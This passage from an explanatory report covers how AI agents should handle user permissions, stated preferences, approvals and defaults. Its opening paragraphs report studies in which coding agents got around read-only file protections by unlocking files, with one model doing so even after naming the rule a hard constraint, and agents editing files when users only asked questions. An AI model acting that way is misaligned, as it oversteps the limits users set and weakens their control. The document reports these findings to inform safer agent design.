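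A user may also write a standing rule that later gets in the way of the agent's task. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. The agent had to edit a file, but the file was read-only. Without a written rule, the three agents each got around the protection, by unlocking the file or by other means, in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions, and in one of these it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not break the rule in any session, though zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

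Some users try to keep control by asking questions instead of giving orders. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the user only asked questions like "why is this slow?", but the agents sometimes edited, created or deleted files in response. Kimi K3 did this in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of the edits changed only comments or notes, which many users would not mind.

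A builder can reasonably rely on plain-language instructions for matters of taste, where an occasional lapse does little harm. If a single lapse would do serious harm, a separate program should enforce the rule. The enforcement has to apply to the builder's own shortcuts too, since some products ignore part of what their users have chosen.

### Training an agent on stated preferences

Developers can also train agents to follow the preferences users state. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (November 2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on tasks in which simulated users had different preferences about how the agent should ask questions. They started with detailed coding and research requests and had a language model make them vague, cutting the coding requests from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent had a reason to ask questions because the simulated user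 could still see the full request. They wrote twenty preferences, trained on twelve and kept eight for testing.

| Use | Subject | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How many questions | None; at least three; one at a time; several in a single turn |
| Training | When to ask | Only at the beginning; only after trying and getting stuck |
| Training | Kind of question | Short; detailed; multiple choice; simple enough for an amateur; technical questions welcome; no preference |
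| Testing | Format | In Italian; in at least five languages; all in capitals; without commas; in the data format JSON; with a joke; with excerpts from code or documents; exactly three sentences long |

The reward for each attempt is the sum of three parts: success at the task, the quality of the questions, and compliance with the user's preference. For quality, the agent gains 0.05 if every question is easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do extra work. For compliance, it gains another 0.05 if it complies fully, and the penalty for a violation depends on the preference. The agent loses 1 for asking anything if the user wanted no questions, 0.5 for an open question if the user wanted multiple choice, and 0.1 for a long-winded question if the user wanted short ones. Simple counts or text checks are enough to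 judge compliance with six of the preferences, and most of the others need a language model as judge.

These penalties are the builder's estimate of how much each violation bothers a user, and they are the same for everyone with that preference. The training method keeps the total reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has failed the task therefore loses at most 0.1 by ignoring the preference, whereas a successful agent can lose the entire reward.

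Training raised compliance from 69% to 89% on the coding task, which was to find the functions that needed changing, and from 65% to 77% on the research task. When Sun and colleagues removed the compliance part of the reward, compliance fell below its starting level, to 47% on the coding task and 55% on the research task. An agent can therefore get better at the work while getting worse at respecting preferences. Among the models without this training, GPT-5 was the best at finding the functions, but it complied only 13% of the time on that task.

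Average compliance also rose on the eight preferences held out for testing. Without the compliance reward, the share of questions in the requested JSON format fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. But all eight preferences are simple matters of format, and learning to ask questions in Italian is very different from learning what a new user's rule about spending permits. None of the twenty preferences covers what the agent may do without asking, so the study offers only indirect evidence about initiative.

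The scoring also omits sessions in which the agent asked no questions, so an agent gets no credit for staying silent when the user wanted no questions. After training, the agent asked a question on every vague coding request, up from 50%. If any of those requests came from users who wanted no questions, the agent ignored their preference.

GPT-5-Nano played the user during training. With other models in that role, the same trained agent's compliance ranged from 83% to 96%, so the score depends partly on which model plays the user. Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. They judged that the trained agent followed their preferences in 68% of sessions, a higher share than for GPT-5 or the original model. This was lower than in the simulations, but the task was also harder because the agent had to repair the code as well as find the right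 place. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Some complained of repeated questions or questions in the wrong format.

### What a statement should cover

The rule "Ask before spending" leaves out most of the details an agent needs. Yan suggests making rules more specific by recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. A spending limit should also state the period it covers. The $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass each fit within a limit of $30 per purchase, but together they exceed a limit of $30 per trip.

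A builder could also separate purchases the task needs from extras. The budget traveller could then ban extras without losing the ride to the airport, and the business traveller could allow extras up to a limit. The system would have to judge which purchases the task needs and would sometimes be wrong, so it should ask the user about borderline cases.

An agent needs one setting for when it may ask questions and another for what it may do without asking. "Don't bother me" could mean "buy whatever you think I need" or "skip anything I didn't ask for". The business traveller would mean the first, but another busy person might mean the second. An agent that may neither act on its own nor ask should leave out anything the user didn't request.

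People could choose better rules if they saw the consequences first. Yan recommends showing them examples of the actions that "ask" would send back to them, with an estimate of how often this would happen. For spending on the simulated day, the preview would list the ride, the insurance and the pass. A builder with access to a user's recent activity could show which of last month's actions each rule would have allowed, blocked or sent back. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown treats silence as consent, so it suits the business traveller better than the ask-first traveller, who might be driving when it starts.

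No statement covers everything, and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences settle what to do. An agent may then take an action that the user never authorized and present it as the user's choice. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule with three cases:

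1. **Act if one action fits every reasonable reading.** A traveller asks for a seat "near the front". Row 4 qualifies whether that means the first five rows or the first ten, so the agent can book it.
2. **Ask if each reading is possible but no action fits them all.** A traveller asks for "my usual seat", and past bookings include both window and aisle seats.
3. **Propose the smallest permitted change if the request is impossible.** A traveller wants the front row for under $20, but the cheapest seat there costs $30. The agent can ask whether to raise the limit.

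Li and colleagues also found that a model can correctly choose whether to act, ask or propose a change and still produce an unusable action, question or proposal. Builders should therefore check the wording of a question as well as the decision to ask it.

### When a statement should lapse

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user has stopped consenting, and usually has no way to notice. An agent can also apply a permission given for one purpose to another. Suppose the business traveller tells the assistant to get whatever makes Tuesday's work trip easier. If the assistant still has that permission in August, it may charge lounge passes for a family holiday to the traveller's own card.

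Revoking a permission can be hard. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of the six allow it only between sessions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, new sessions started without earlier permissions, but reopening an old session brought them back. The researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. An agent's settings should therefore list every active permission, and a revocation should apply to old sessions too.

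Permissions should generally expire sooner than prohibitions, because an agent can take an unwanted action under a permission the user has forgotten. When the user forgets a prohibition, the agent usually just asks a needless question or leaves an errand undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible results, with continuous checks and automatic revocation. A permission for a particular task can expire when the task ends.

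For standing permissions, the builder has to decide how often to ask whether the user still agrees. Suppose a user silently changes their mind with a small probability λ each month, the agent uses the permission n times a month, each unwanted action costs c, and a reminder costs q. If the agent asks every T months, reminders cost q/T a month and unwanted actions cost about ncλT/2. The total is lowest when

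T = √(2q / (ncλ)).

An agent might make four purchases a month for a user who has a 2% chance each month of changing their mind, with each reminder costing $2. If an unwanted purchase costs the user $5, the agent should check with them about every three months. If it costs $60, the agent should check about once a month. The formula assumes that the user doesn't notice an unwanted purchase before the next reminder, so people who read their receipts need fewer reminders. A new payment card, employer or tool should trigger a check straight away.

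### When a later approval conflicts with a statement

People do not always stick to what they said. In 56 cases, a participant in Yan's study said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take a particular overreach action, but later chose an "ask" rule that covered it. When the prompt came, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked without much thought. The prompts did not remind them of their earlier answers, and a reminder might have prevented some approvals.

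How much an approval says about the user's wishes depends on how carefully the user reads. Suppose a user has said never to buy extras, and there is a 20% chance that they would nevertheless want this lounge pass. A user who wants the pass approves it, while a user who doesn't want it notices and refuses with probability s. After an approval, the chance that the user really wants the pass is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − s)).

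If s is 0.8, the approval raises the chance that the earlier statement was wrong from 20% to 56%. If s is 0.136, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the chance rises only to 22%. A hasty approval is therefore poor evidence that the earlier statement was wrong.

The agent should normally treat such an approval as permission for that one action and leave the rule unchanged. For an expensive or irreversible action, it should remind the user of the rule before accepting the approval. An unprompted request such as "buy me a lounge pass" is much stronger evidence of what the user wants than a click, because the purchase was the user's own idea. The request can override the rule for that purchase, but the user has not asked for more passes on later trips.

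Repeated exceptions may mean the rule is too broad. Yan suggests that the system could then propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient while still asking about new ones. The confirmation is important. Michael and Roesner describe two systems that update permissions from a user's decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the update.

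A later refusal should count for more than a later approval. If the business traveller has allowed extras but then rejects a lounge pass, the assistant should stop buying passes at once and ask whether the rule has changed. The question takes the traveller a few seconds to answer if the refusal was a slip, whereas ignoring a deliberate refusal would leave them paying for another unwanted pass on the next trip.

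## Predicting one user's approvals from past decisions

If a traveller has turned down the lounge pass on three trips, the assistant has some evidence of what they would approve, even if they never wrote a rule about extras. But one person's record is usually short, and the much longer record of other users' decisions may not reflect that person's preferences. Partial pooling combines the two records and gives each a weight.

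### How much weight other users should get

Suppose other users approve an action 60% of the time and this user has refused it three times. The user's own record gives an approval rate of 0%, which is far too confident after three decisions. The population's rate of 60% takes no account of the refusals. Partial pooling treats the population as if it were k earlier decisions by this user. If the population approves a share m, and the user has approved a out of n requests, the estimate is

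(km + a) / (k + n).

With k = 10, the population counts as six approvals and four refusals, so the estimate falls to 6/13, or 46%. With k = 2, it counts as 1.2 approvals and 0.8 refusals, and the estimate falls to 1.2/5, or 24%.

The right k depends on how widely users differ. If almost everyone approves about 60% of the time, three refusals are probably a coincidence, and the population is still a good guide to this user. If some people nearly always approve and others nearly always refuse, three refusals almost certainly come from someone who nearly always refuses, so the population should count for little. A builder who has measured S, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between users, can calculate k directly:

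k = (1 − S) / S.

The choice of k also determines how soon the agent stops asking. If a wanted action gives the user 10 units of value and a question takes away 1, asking is worthwhile only while the chance of approval is at least 10%.

| S | k | Estimate after three refusals | Refusals in a row before the agent stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10 | 46% | 51 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 24% | 11 |
| 0.81 | 0.23 | 4% | 2 |

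The last row uses the value of S from the example of ten users judging the lounge pass. If a builder used k = 10 for those users, the assistant would offer the budget traveller 51 passes before it stopped. If k is too low, a single accidental refusal lowers the estimate too much. With k = 0.23, it cuts the estimate from 60% to 11%.

The formula is exact if users' approval rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It can be inaccurate when users fall into a few distinct types. For the novices and experts deciding whether to install a package, the formula estimates 14% after three refusals, although even novices approve 20% of the time. In such a population, the agent should estimate how likely the user is to belong to each type and weight each type's approval rate by that likelihood, which here gives 20%.

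An agent that stops asking also stops learning, so it should occasionally ask again, especially when the circumstances have changed.

### What people let an assistant share

Wu and colleagues tested how well a system can predict one person's decisions about sharing personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States to spend about 18 minutes training an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions across eight domains, including entertainment, travel and finance. Each question showed a request, the tool the assistant would use and the data it asked to share with that tool. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked to share data that the task did not need.

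Participants had four options: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. For data that the task needed, they chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so more than half of their answers were one of the two "ask next time" options. They chose "always" most often for entertainment (56%) and least often for finance (22%).

Individuals were fairly consistent within a domain. About 85% of participants gave the same answer, allow or deny, to every request about entertainment or about smart-home devices. Between 32% and 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. Some of this consistency comes from participants saying yes so often. They allowed 92% of the requests to share data with a film database, and a person who allowed 92% of requests at random would allow three in a row 78% of the time. Participants answered in one sitting, so the exercise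 didn't test whether they would give the same answers two weeks later.

How much people disagreed depended on the type of data. Nearly everyone agreed about hobbies and music, but people split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details.

### Combining a language model with similar users' decisions

Wu and colleagues' predictor has two parts. In one, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) reads a description of the user and a list of the user's past decisions, then predicts whether the user would allow or deny a new request. The description covers age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. Because the model reads requests as text, it can predict decisions about types of data that the user's past decisions don't cover.

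The other part uses collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products bought by similar customers. It represents users and requests as points in a network and links them through past decisions. Each point gets a list of numbers, which the system repeatedly averages with the lists of neighbouring points, so users who made similar decisions end up with similar lists. To make a prediction, the system multiplies each number in a user's list by the matching number in a request's list and adds up the results. It predicts "allow" if the total is above a threshold.

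To combine the parts, the researchers added the most reliable collaborative predictions, which covered 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Adding all the collaborative predictions made the results worse. The method is a loose form of partial pooling, but nobody sets k, so the builder can't easily tell how much weight other users' decisions receive. The language model followed the correct collaborative predictions almost every time, but it also tended to follow the incorrect ones.

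Accuracy rose with the amount of history in the prompt. In the table, "wrongly shared" is a percentage of the data that users wanted to withhold, and "wrongly withheld" is a percentage of the data they were willing to share.

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Wrongly shared | Wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
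| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first one to four queries added 10.8 percentage points. A query usually involved more than one decision, because the assistant often requested several pieces of data. With the full history, the language model alone scored 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone scored 83.3%, so combining them helped only slightly.

The predictor also gave a confidence level with each prediction. It was right 94.4% of the time on the 26% of cases where its confidence was highest, which implies about 82% on the rest. An agent that decided only those confident cases would still leave the user with three quarters of the prompts. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on the 27% of cases where its confidence was highest, but it can't make predictions about types of data it has never seen.

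### How good is 85%?

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were "allow", so a rule that always answered "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time, more often than the predictor was without any history.

The predictor without history could still be a better choice than always allowing, because it less often shares data that the user wanted to withhold. In every 100 decisions, always allowing makes about 31 mistakes, all of them unwanted sharing. The predictor without history makes about 33, but only nine are unwanted sharing, and the rest withhold data needlessly. It is therefore the better choice if unwanted sharing is at least 12% worse than needless withholding. With the full history, the predictor makes about 15 mistakes, five of which are unwanted sharing.

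Another simple rule always predicts each user's own most common answer. If someone allows 95% of requests, this rule is right 95% of the time without considering what data is involved. Builders should compare any personal predictor with this rule, because only the improvement over it shows that the predictor can tell which requests a user would answer differently from usual.

Wu and colleagues also left out every "ask next time" answer, counting only "always" and "never". They dropped participants who had given these firm answers on fewer than five queries, which left 181 people. The 85.1% figure therefore describes decisions on which people had already made up their minds. The correct prediction for an "ask next time" answer is "ask", which the predictor cannot output. Someone like the ask-first traveller, who would choose "ask next time" throughout, would not appear in the data. Low confidence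 is a poor substitute for an "ask" option, because a user can be entirely predictable and still want to be asked.

### Users with inaccurate predictions

Average accuracy was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Ranking users by accuracy would produce some gap by chance alone. If the predictor's true accuracy were 85% for everyone, with about 42 decisions per user, the best fifth would average about 93% and the worst about 77%. The actual gap is nearly twice as wide, so the predictor seems to work much better for some users than for others.

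The worst-predicted users had slightly less history than the best-predicted, averaging 9.4 past queries compared with 11.7. Their decisions also tended to vary more between domains. One user readily shared data about travel, health and smart-home devices but refused to share it for finance, shopping and social media. The predictor was right about this person only 49% of the time, probably because it applied the pattern from one set of domains to the other. A builder could reduce such errors by keeping a separate estimate for each domain and partially pooling a user's estimates across domains, just as partial pooling combines estimates across users.

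The predictor was also least accurate for the types of data that people disagreed about most. The middle column shows the chance that two randomly chosen people would give different answers, calculated from the standard deviations that Wu and colleagues report.

| Type of data | Chance that two people disagree | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 6% | 100% |
| Relationship preferences | 9% | 98.1% |
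| Travel destination | 13% | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | 47% | 75.9% |
| Driving licence number | 48% | 71.4% |
| Employment details | 50% | 63.6% |
| Payment details | 46% | 59.1% |

Personal predictions are hardly necessary for hobbies, since one answer would suit almost everyone. They would be most useful for payment details, but there the prediction was "deny" for nearly everyone, including in 87.5% of the decisions in which users were willing to share.

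Personalization can make predictions worse for some users. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions about phone app permissions from 307 people, along with a short statement of each person's views on privacy. Giving GPT-4o the statement raised its agreement with users' decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, but the change for individuals ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. If the changes followed a bell curve, the reported effect size implies that predictions got worse for about a third of the participants.

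Whenever an agent asks a user for approval, it can predict the answer in two ways, once from that user's past decisions and once from the pooled decisions of many users, then check which prediction was right. If the personal predictions do worse over a few dozen approval requests, the agent should go back to the pooled ones for that user.

### Asking about expertise

When an agent has little history for a user, it can ask what the user knows. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) describes PASSING, a system that does this before answering a question. It places the user on a five-level scale from novice to expert, because novices and experts need different explanations.

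The wording of a request was a poor guide to the user's expertise, since anyone can paste in a paragraph of jargon. Given only the question, GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 28% of one set of exam questions and 83% of another, and its answers often changed when it judged the same question several times. PASSING instead asks users an average of 1.2 questions about their knowledge and reasoning, using lines of questioning that it developed in practice conversations with simulated users.

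PASSING, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, correctly identified the level of new simulated users 77% of the time on one set of questions and 87% on the other. Methods that asked no questions scored between 16% and 22%, about the same as guessing among five levels. Cao and Huang also recruited ten graduate students in computer science and AI to play users at each level. Accuracy was then 69% and 77%, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the underlying model, it was 67% and 56%.

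The students worked from written descriptions of how people at each level think, and PASSING classifies users by the same five-level theory. Real people are probably harder to classify, because a novice may bluff and an expert in a hurry may answer so briefly that they seem not to know.

Even so, a rough classification can help an agent predict approval. In the package example, knowing each user's group reduces the agent's error rate from 45% to 15%. A question that sorted users into the two groups with 77% accuracy would reduce it to about 31%, and one past decision about the same package would reduce it to 25%. Questions about expertise are therefore most useful at the start of an unfamiliar task, when no relevant decisions exist and one answer can inform many later predictions.

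### What a click is worth as evidence

Most of a user's history will consist of approvals, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, and many of these may be habit. Suppose a user would refuse half of the agent's requests on reflection but notices only 13.6% of the objectionable ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The user will then refuse 0.5 × 13.6% = 6.8% of prompts and approve about 93%. A predictor that learns from this record will correctly predict the user's next click, but it will approve many requests that the user would refuse on reflection.

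More approvals from a habitual user add little evidence. Each one multiplies the odds that the user wants the action by only about 1.16, so ten multiply them by 4.3. A single approval from someone who notices 80% of objectionable requests multiplies them by 5. Even the 4.3 overstates the evidence from the habitual user, because it assumes that each click is an independent chance to notice a problem.

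Habits also strengthen with time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests. Their approval rates could rise while their preferences stayed the same, and a predictor would treat the rise as growing trust. The researchers therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Some users could not have known what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Approving that prompt is evidence about how the user reacts to a familiar-looking command, not about whether they accept what the script does. In another 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval and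 so never decided on the action. An agent should not record such actions as approvals, because it would then be learning from its own behaviour.

Past refusals seem to be better evidence of what a user would decide than past approvals. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons, including 611 that differed from what the participant had chosen. Participants sided with the model's refusal 60% of the time when they had first chosen "allow", but with its approval only 27% of the time when they had first chosen "deny". Some people may have deferred to a confident explanation, but deference alone would not explain this difference.

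A refusal can still be ambiguous. When an agent wants to delete a file, one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* asks why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete it personally. An agent that recorded this refusal as "keep the file" would misinterpret it. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, which would take one extra button on the prompt.

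A builder can correct for habitual approvals by showing users a sample of the actions they approved the day before and asking which they would take back. If users refuse a share r of prompts and would take back a share g of the actions they approved, the refusal rate on reflection is

r + (1 − r)g.

For the user who refuses 6.8% of prompts, g would be about 46%, and the formula gives 0.068 + 0.932 × 0.46 ≈ 50%, the correct rate. The builder can also use the answers to see which kinds of approval were careless, then remove those from the training data or count each as a fraction of a decision. The correction depends on an accurate review, and hindsight can make people too forgiving.

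### Using a preference outside its context

An agent can be misled by a user's past decision, even a careful one, if it applies that decision in the wrong situation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a memory of each user's preferences about things like humour, emojis and nicknames, then asked them to write formal messages to people such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had marked which preferences were suitable for each message.

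GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One message to an insurance agent was signed "Rambo", the user's preferred nickname. All the models could recall the preferences perfectly when asked, so better memory would not have helped. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, and they still applied suitable preferences almost as often. A preference about how an assistant talks to its user may not extend to how it writes to someone else, even if the preference is stable across tasks, as Xu and colleagues say preferences about tone often are.

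Newer models have similar trouble when the circumstances change but the request stays the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same user preference and request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%.

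In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user's prepaid wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation, but in the second it covers only coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose sensibly from four replies both times, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

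These percentages overstate how often models would misuse preferences in everyday use, because every pair contains a situation designed to make the preference unsuitable. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each possibility, which would sometimes be sensible. Most of the models did much better when choosing from a list, and seven of the eight made both choices correctly in 54% to 66% of pairs. A builder could therefore have an agent list several possible actions, including one that sets the remembered preference aside, before it chooses. A stricter instruction helped less, raising GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers from 18% to 27%.

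Partial pooling can allow for context by counting a past decision as only a fraction w of a decision if it comes from a different situation:

(km + wa) / (k + wn).

Suppose the budget traveller has refused three lounge passes on personal trips and is now travelling at an employer's expense. With k = 2 and w = 1, the assistant would estimate a 24% chance of approval. If each personal trip counts a third as much as a work trip (w = 1/3), the estimate rises to 1.2/3 = 40%. A builder can choose w by asking a sample of users about the same action in both situations. The more often their answers change, the smaller w should be. The builder can also give old decisions less weight, since a user who refused two years ago may have had less money then.

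### The privacy cost of keeping a history

A record of permission decisions is itself sensitive. An entry in the predictor's prompt might show that a user asked for last year's tax filing, that a tax tool requested their social security number, and that they refused. One of the imaginary tools Wu and colleagues used was called PregnancyPal. Refusing to share data with such a tool protects the data but still leaves a record that the user was dealing with the tool.

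Collaborative filtering increases the privacy risk because it requires collecting many people's decisions in one place. An agent can also leak sensitive details from memory while it works. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models revealed such details even though they were irrelevant to the task.

The people who would benefit most from predictions based on their past decisions may be the least willing to have those decisions recorded. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, very privacy-conscious participants gained disproportionately from personalization because their preferences were furthest from everyone else's. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of respondents would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and some of them would presumably also object to a permanent log of their decisions. If cautious people opt out, they will have to rely on a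 population average that comes from more permissive users and overstates what they would approve.

A builder can limit the downside by storing less user data. The last increase in history tested, from 3–12 queries to 4–16, raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, although it still reduced wrongful sharing by 3.5 points. With demographic details but no history, the predictor scored below the rule of always allowing, and what it did achieve may have come from general knowledge about which data are sensitive. A builder should test a version without age, gender and education before collecting them.

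Partial pooling needs very little data about each person. For each type of action, the agent can store the numbers of approvals and refusals on the user's own device and delete the requests. The builder can estimate m and k from a survey of volunteers and send the same values to every device, so no user's decisions have to leave their device. But if the categories turn out to be wrong, the stored counts can't be sorted into new ones.

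Short written guidelines can also replace a detailed log. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system that learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. A guideline such as "ask before changing the database" could replace dozens of log entries, and the user could read, correct or delete it.

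## Choosing a default for users the agent does not know

A new user has no past decisions to learn from, and many users will never write a rule. The agent will follow the default for all of them, possibly for years, because people tend to keep whatever setting they start with. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of why people do or don't insure themselves, describes an American company that changed how staff joined its retirement plan. A year after joining the company, 86% of employees who had been enrolled automatically were in the plan, compared with 49% of those who had to sign up. Both groups were free to change the setting, so the default determined whether about 37 in every 100 employees were in the plan.

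*Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis that found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations. That estimate may be too high, because the meta-analysis covers published studies and journals tend to reject studies that find no effect. Keeping a default takes no effort, and people may also read it as a recommendation. If an agent acts without asking by default, a user may assume the developer judged this safe for them, when the developer judged only that it was safe for most people.

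Users notice sooner when a default makes an agent ask too often than when it lets the agent act too freely. Each needless question reminds them that they can change the setting. Otherwise, they may learn about the setting only after the agent has done something they didn't want.

### Three rules for choosing

A builder could pick the default with the lowest average loss across users, or the one whose largest loss to any single user is smallest. Or the agent could keep asking each new user questions until it knows what that person wants. Two invented cases, each with 100 new users, show where these rules lead to different choices.

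In the first case, a coding agent is fixing a bug when it notices a misspelt error message in the same file. Of 100 users, 90 would like the agent to correct it and 10 would rather it left the message alone. Undoing the correction takes $1 worth of attention from each of the 10. Answering a question from the agent takes $2 worth from any user. If the agent leaves the mistake, each of the 90 has to find and fix it later, which takes $3 worth.

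In the second case, a travel assistant could add $12 insurance to a booking. Ninety-seven travellers want it and would each lose $5 without it. The other three would refuse, and the charge would cost each of them $60 because it overdraws their account. As before, each question costs $2.

| What the agent does | Edit: total cost | Edit: largest cost to one user | Purchase: total cost | Purchase: largest cost to one user |
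|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | $10 | $1 | $180 | $60 |
| Asks | $200 | $2 | $200 | $2 |
| Leaves it | $270 | $3 | $485 | $5 |

For the edit, acting has both the lowest average cost and the smallest worst-case loss. Asking until the agent knows the user would be wasteful, because the ten users who object can teach it the same thing by undoing the change, at a total cost of $10 instead of $200. This works only if users see the edit and know how to reverse it. If one novice needed $10 worth of time to undo it, a builder protecting the worst-off user would have the agent ask, though adding an undo button would be a better solution.

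The rules conflict on the purchase. Buying has the lowest average cost, but three people pay all of it. A builder who wants to protect them would have the agent ask everyone on every trip. If the agent asked only until it knew each user's preference, asking would cost $200 on the first trip and almost nothing after that. Buying could also cost money only once, if the three users noticed the charge and complained, but they would have paid $180 between them before the agent learned what it could have asked.

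The lowest-average-cost rule depends on good estimates of rare losses. If four travellers in 100 would refuse the insurance instead of three, buying would cost $240 and the builder should switch to asking. Protecting the worst-off user ignores how rare a loss is, and among a million users, almost any action or question would hurt someone badly. A builder can instead set a limit, such as exposing no more than one user in a thousand to a loss above $50, and then choose the cheapest default within it. Buying the insurance would exceed that limit.

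An agent can ask users what they want until it knows them, but this works only if they can answer. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) found that requiring new employees to choose whether to join a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account in the United States, raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving them to sign up on their own. In their model, requiring a choice is best when people's preferences vary widely and they tend to put decisions off, but poor financial understanding favours automatic enrolment.

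*Deciding by Default*, a law review article, weighs the effort of making decisions against the harm from errors, and warns that requiring a choice about everything would overwhelm people. While most travellers can say whether they want insurance, many users can't say whether a shell command is safe, so asking them about each one produces clicks but little information.

Claude Code has one question that works this way. In auto mode, the agent asks permission before it first reads a file outside the user's working folders. Two of the four possible answers apply to all later reads, and the other two leave the question open. The user makes one decision that is easy to understand, and the agent can remember it.

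### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, suggests that a model imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message. Its responses are then "more like policies than individual choices". In one example, the message asks which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most senders are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so the model can explain which chemicals to keep apart. It should hesitate more if the message asks for detailed instructions on making the gas.

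The share of users with bad intentions matters less than the damage they could do. Askell and colleagues would have the model decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. They would let it carry out other tasks even if most of the users asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Imagining many users making the same request also helps when they all mean well. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to tidy their downloads folder, and five of them keep the only copy of something important there. Deleting old files would suit the other 995, but those five would lose something important. Moving the files to an archive folder would suit nearly everyone, so the agent can do that without knowing who is asking.

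Treating a response as a policy still allows personalisation. The imagined people all share the context the model has, including anything it knows about the user. If the user adds that the folder has a backup, the model can exclude the five people who have only one copy. As the model learns more about the user, the remaining people become more alike, until it is in effect predicting for one person. But the model may imagine these people wrongly, just as a labeler may misjudge the typical user.

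Askell and colleagues also say that a model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but not necessarily fix them. They hold unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, but they also count unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks as a fault. Their advice on bugs is more cautious than the least harmful default for the misspelt message. The difference is reasonable, since fixing a bug can break something else and correcting a spelling rarely does.

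OpenAI has its models imagine an average, reasonable user when they interpret a request, but it applies a different standard to side effects such as purchases, sent emails and deleted files. If it remains unclear which side effects are acceptable, the model's assumptions should be acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. This standard is closer to protecting the user with the most to lose.

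OpenAI prefers that the assistant take steps it can reverse itself rather than steps the user would have to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing. This protects a user who has forgotten about a receipt among the promotions, but it adds a needless question for a user who meant exactly what they typed.

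An assistant that follows these rules must stay within the agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems best for the user. It could correct the misspelling if the scope covers small edits to the file. It would have to ask before buying the insurance, no matter how many travellers would want it, unless the user had already agreed to that kind of spending.

### Claude Code's change of default

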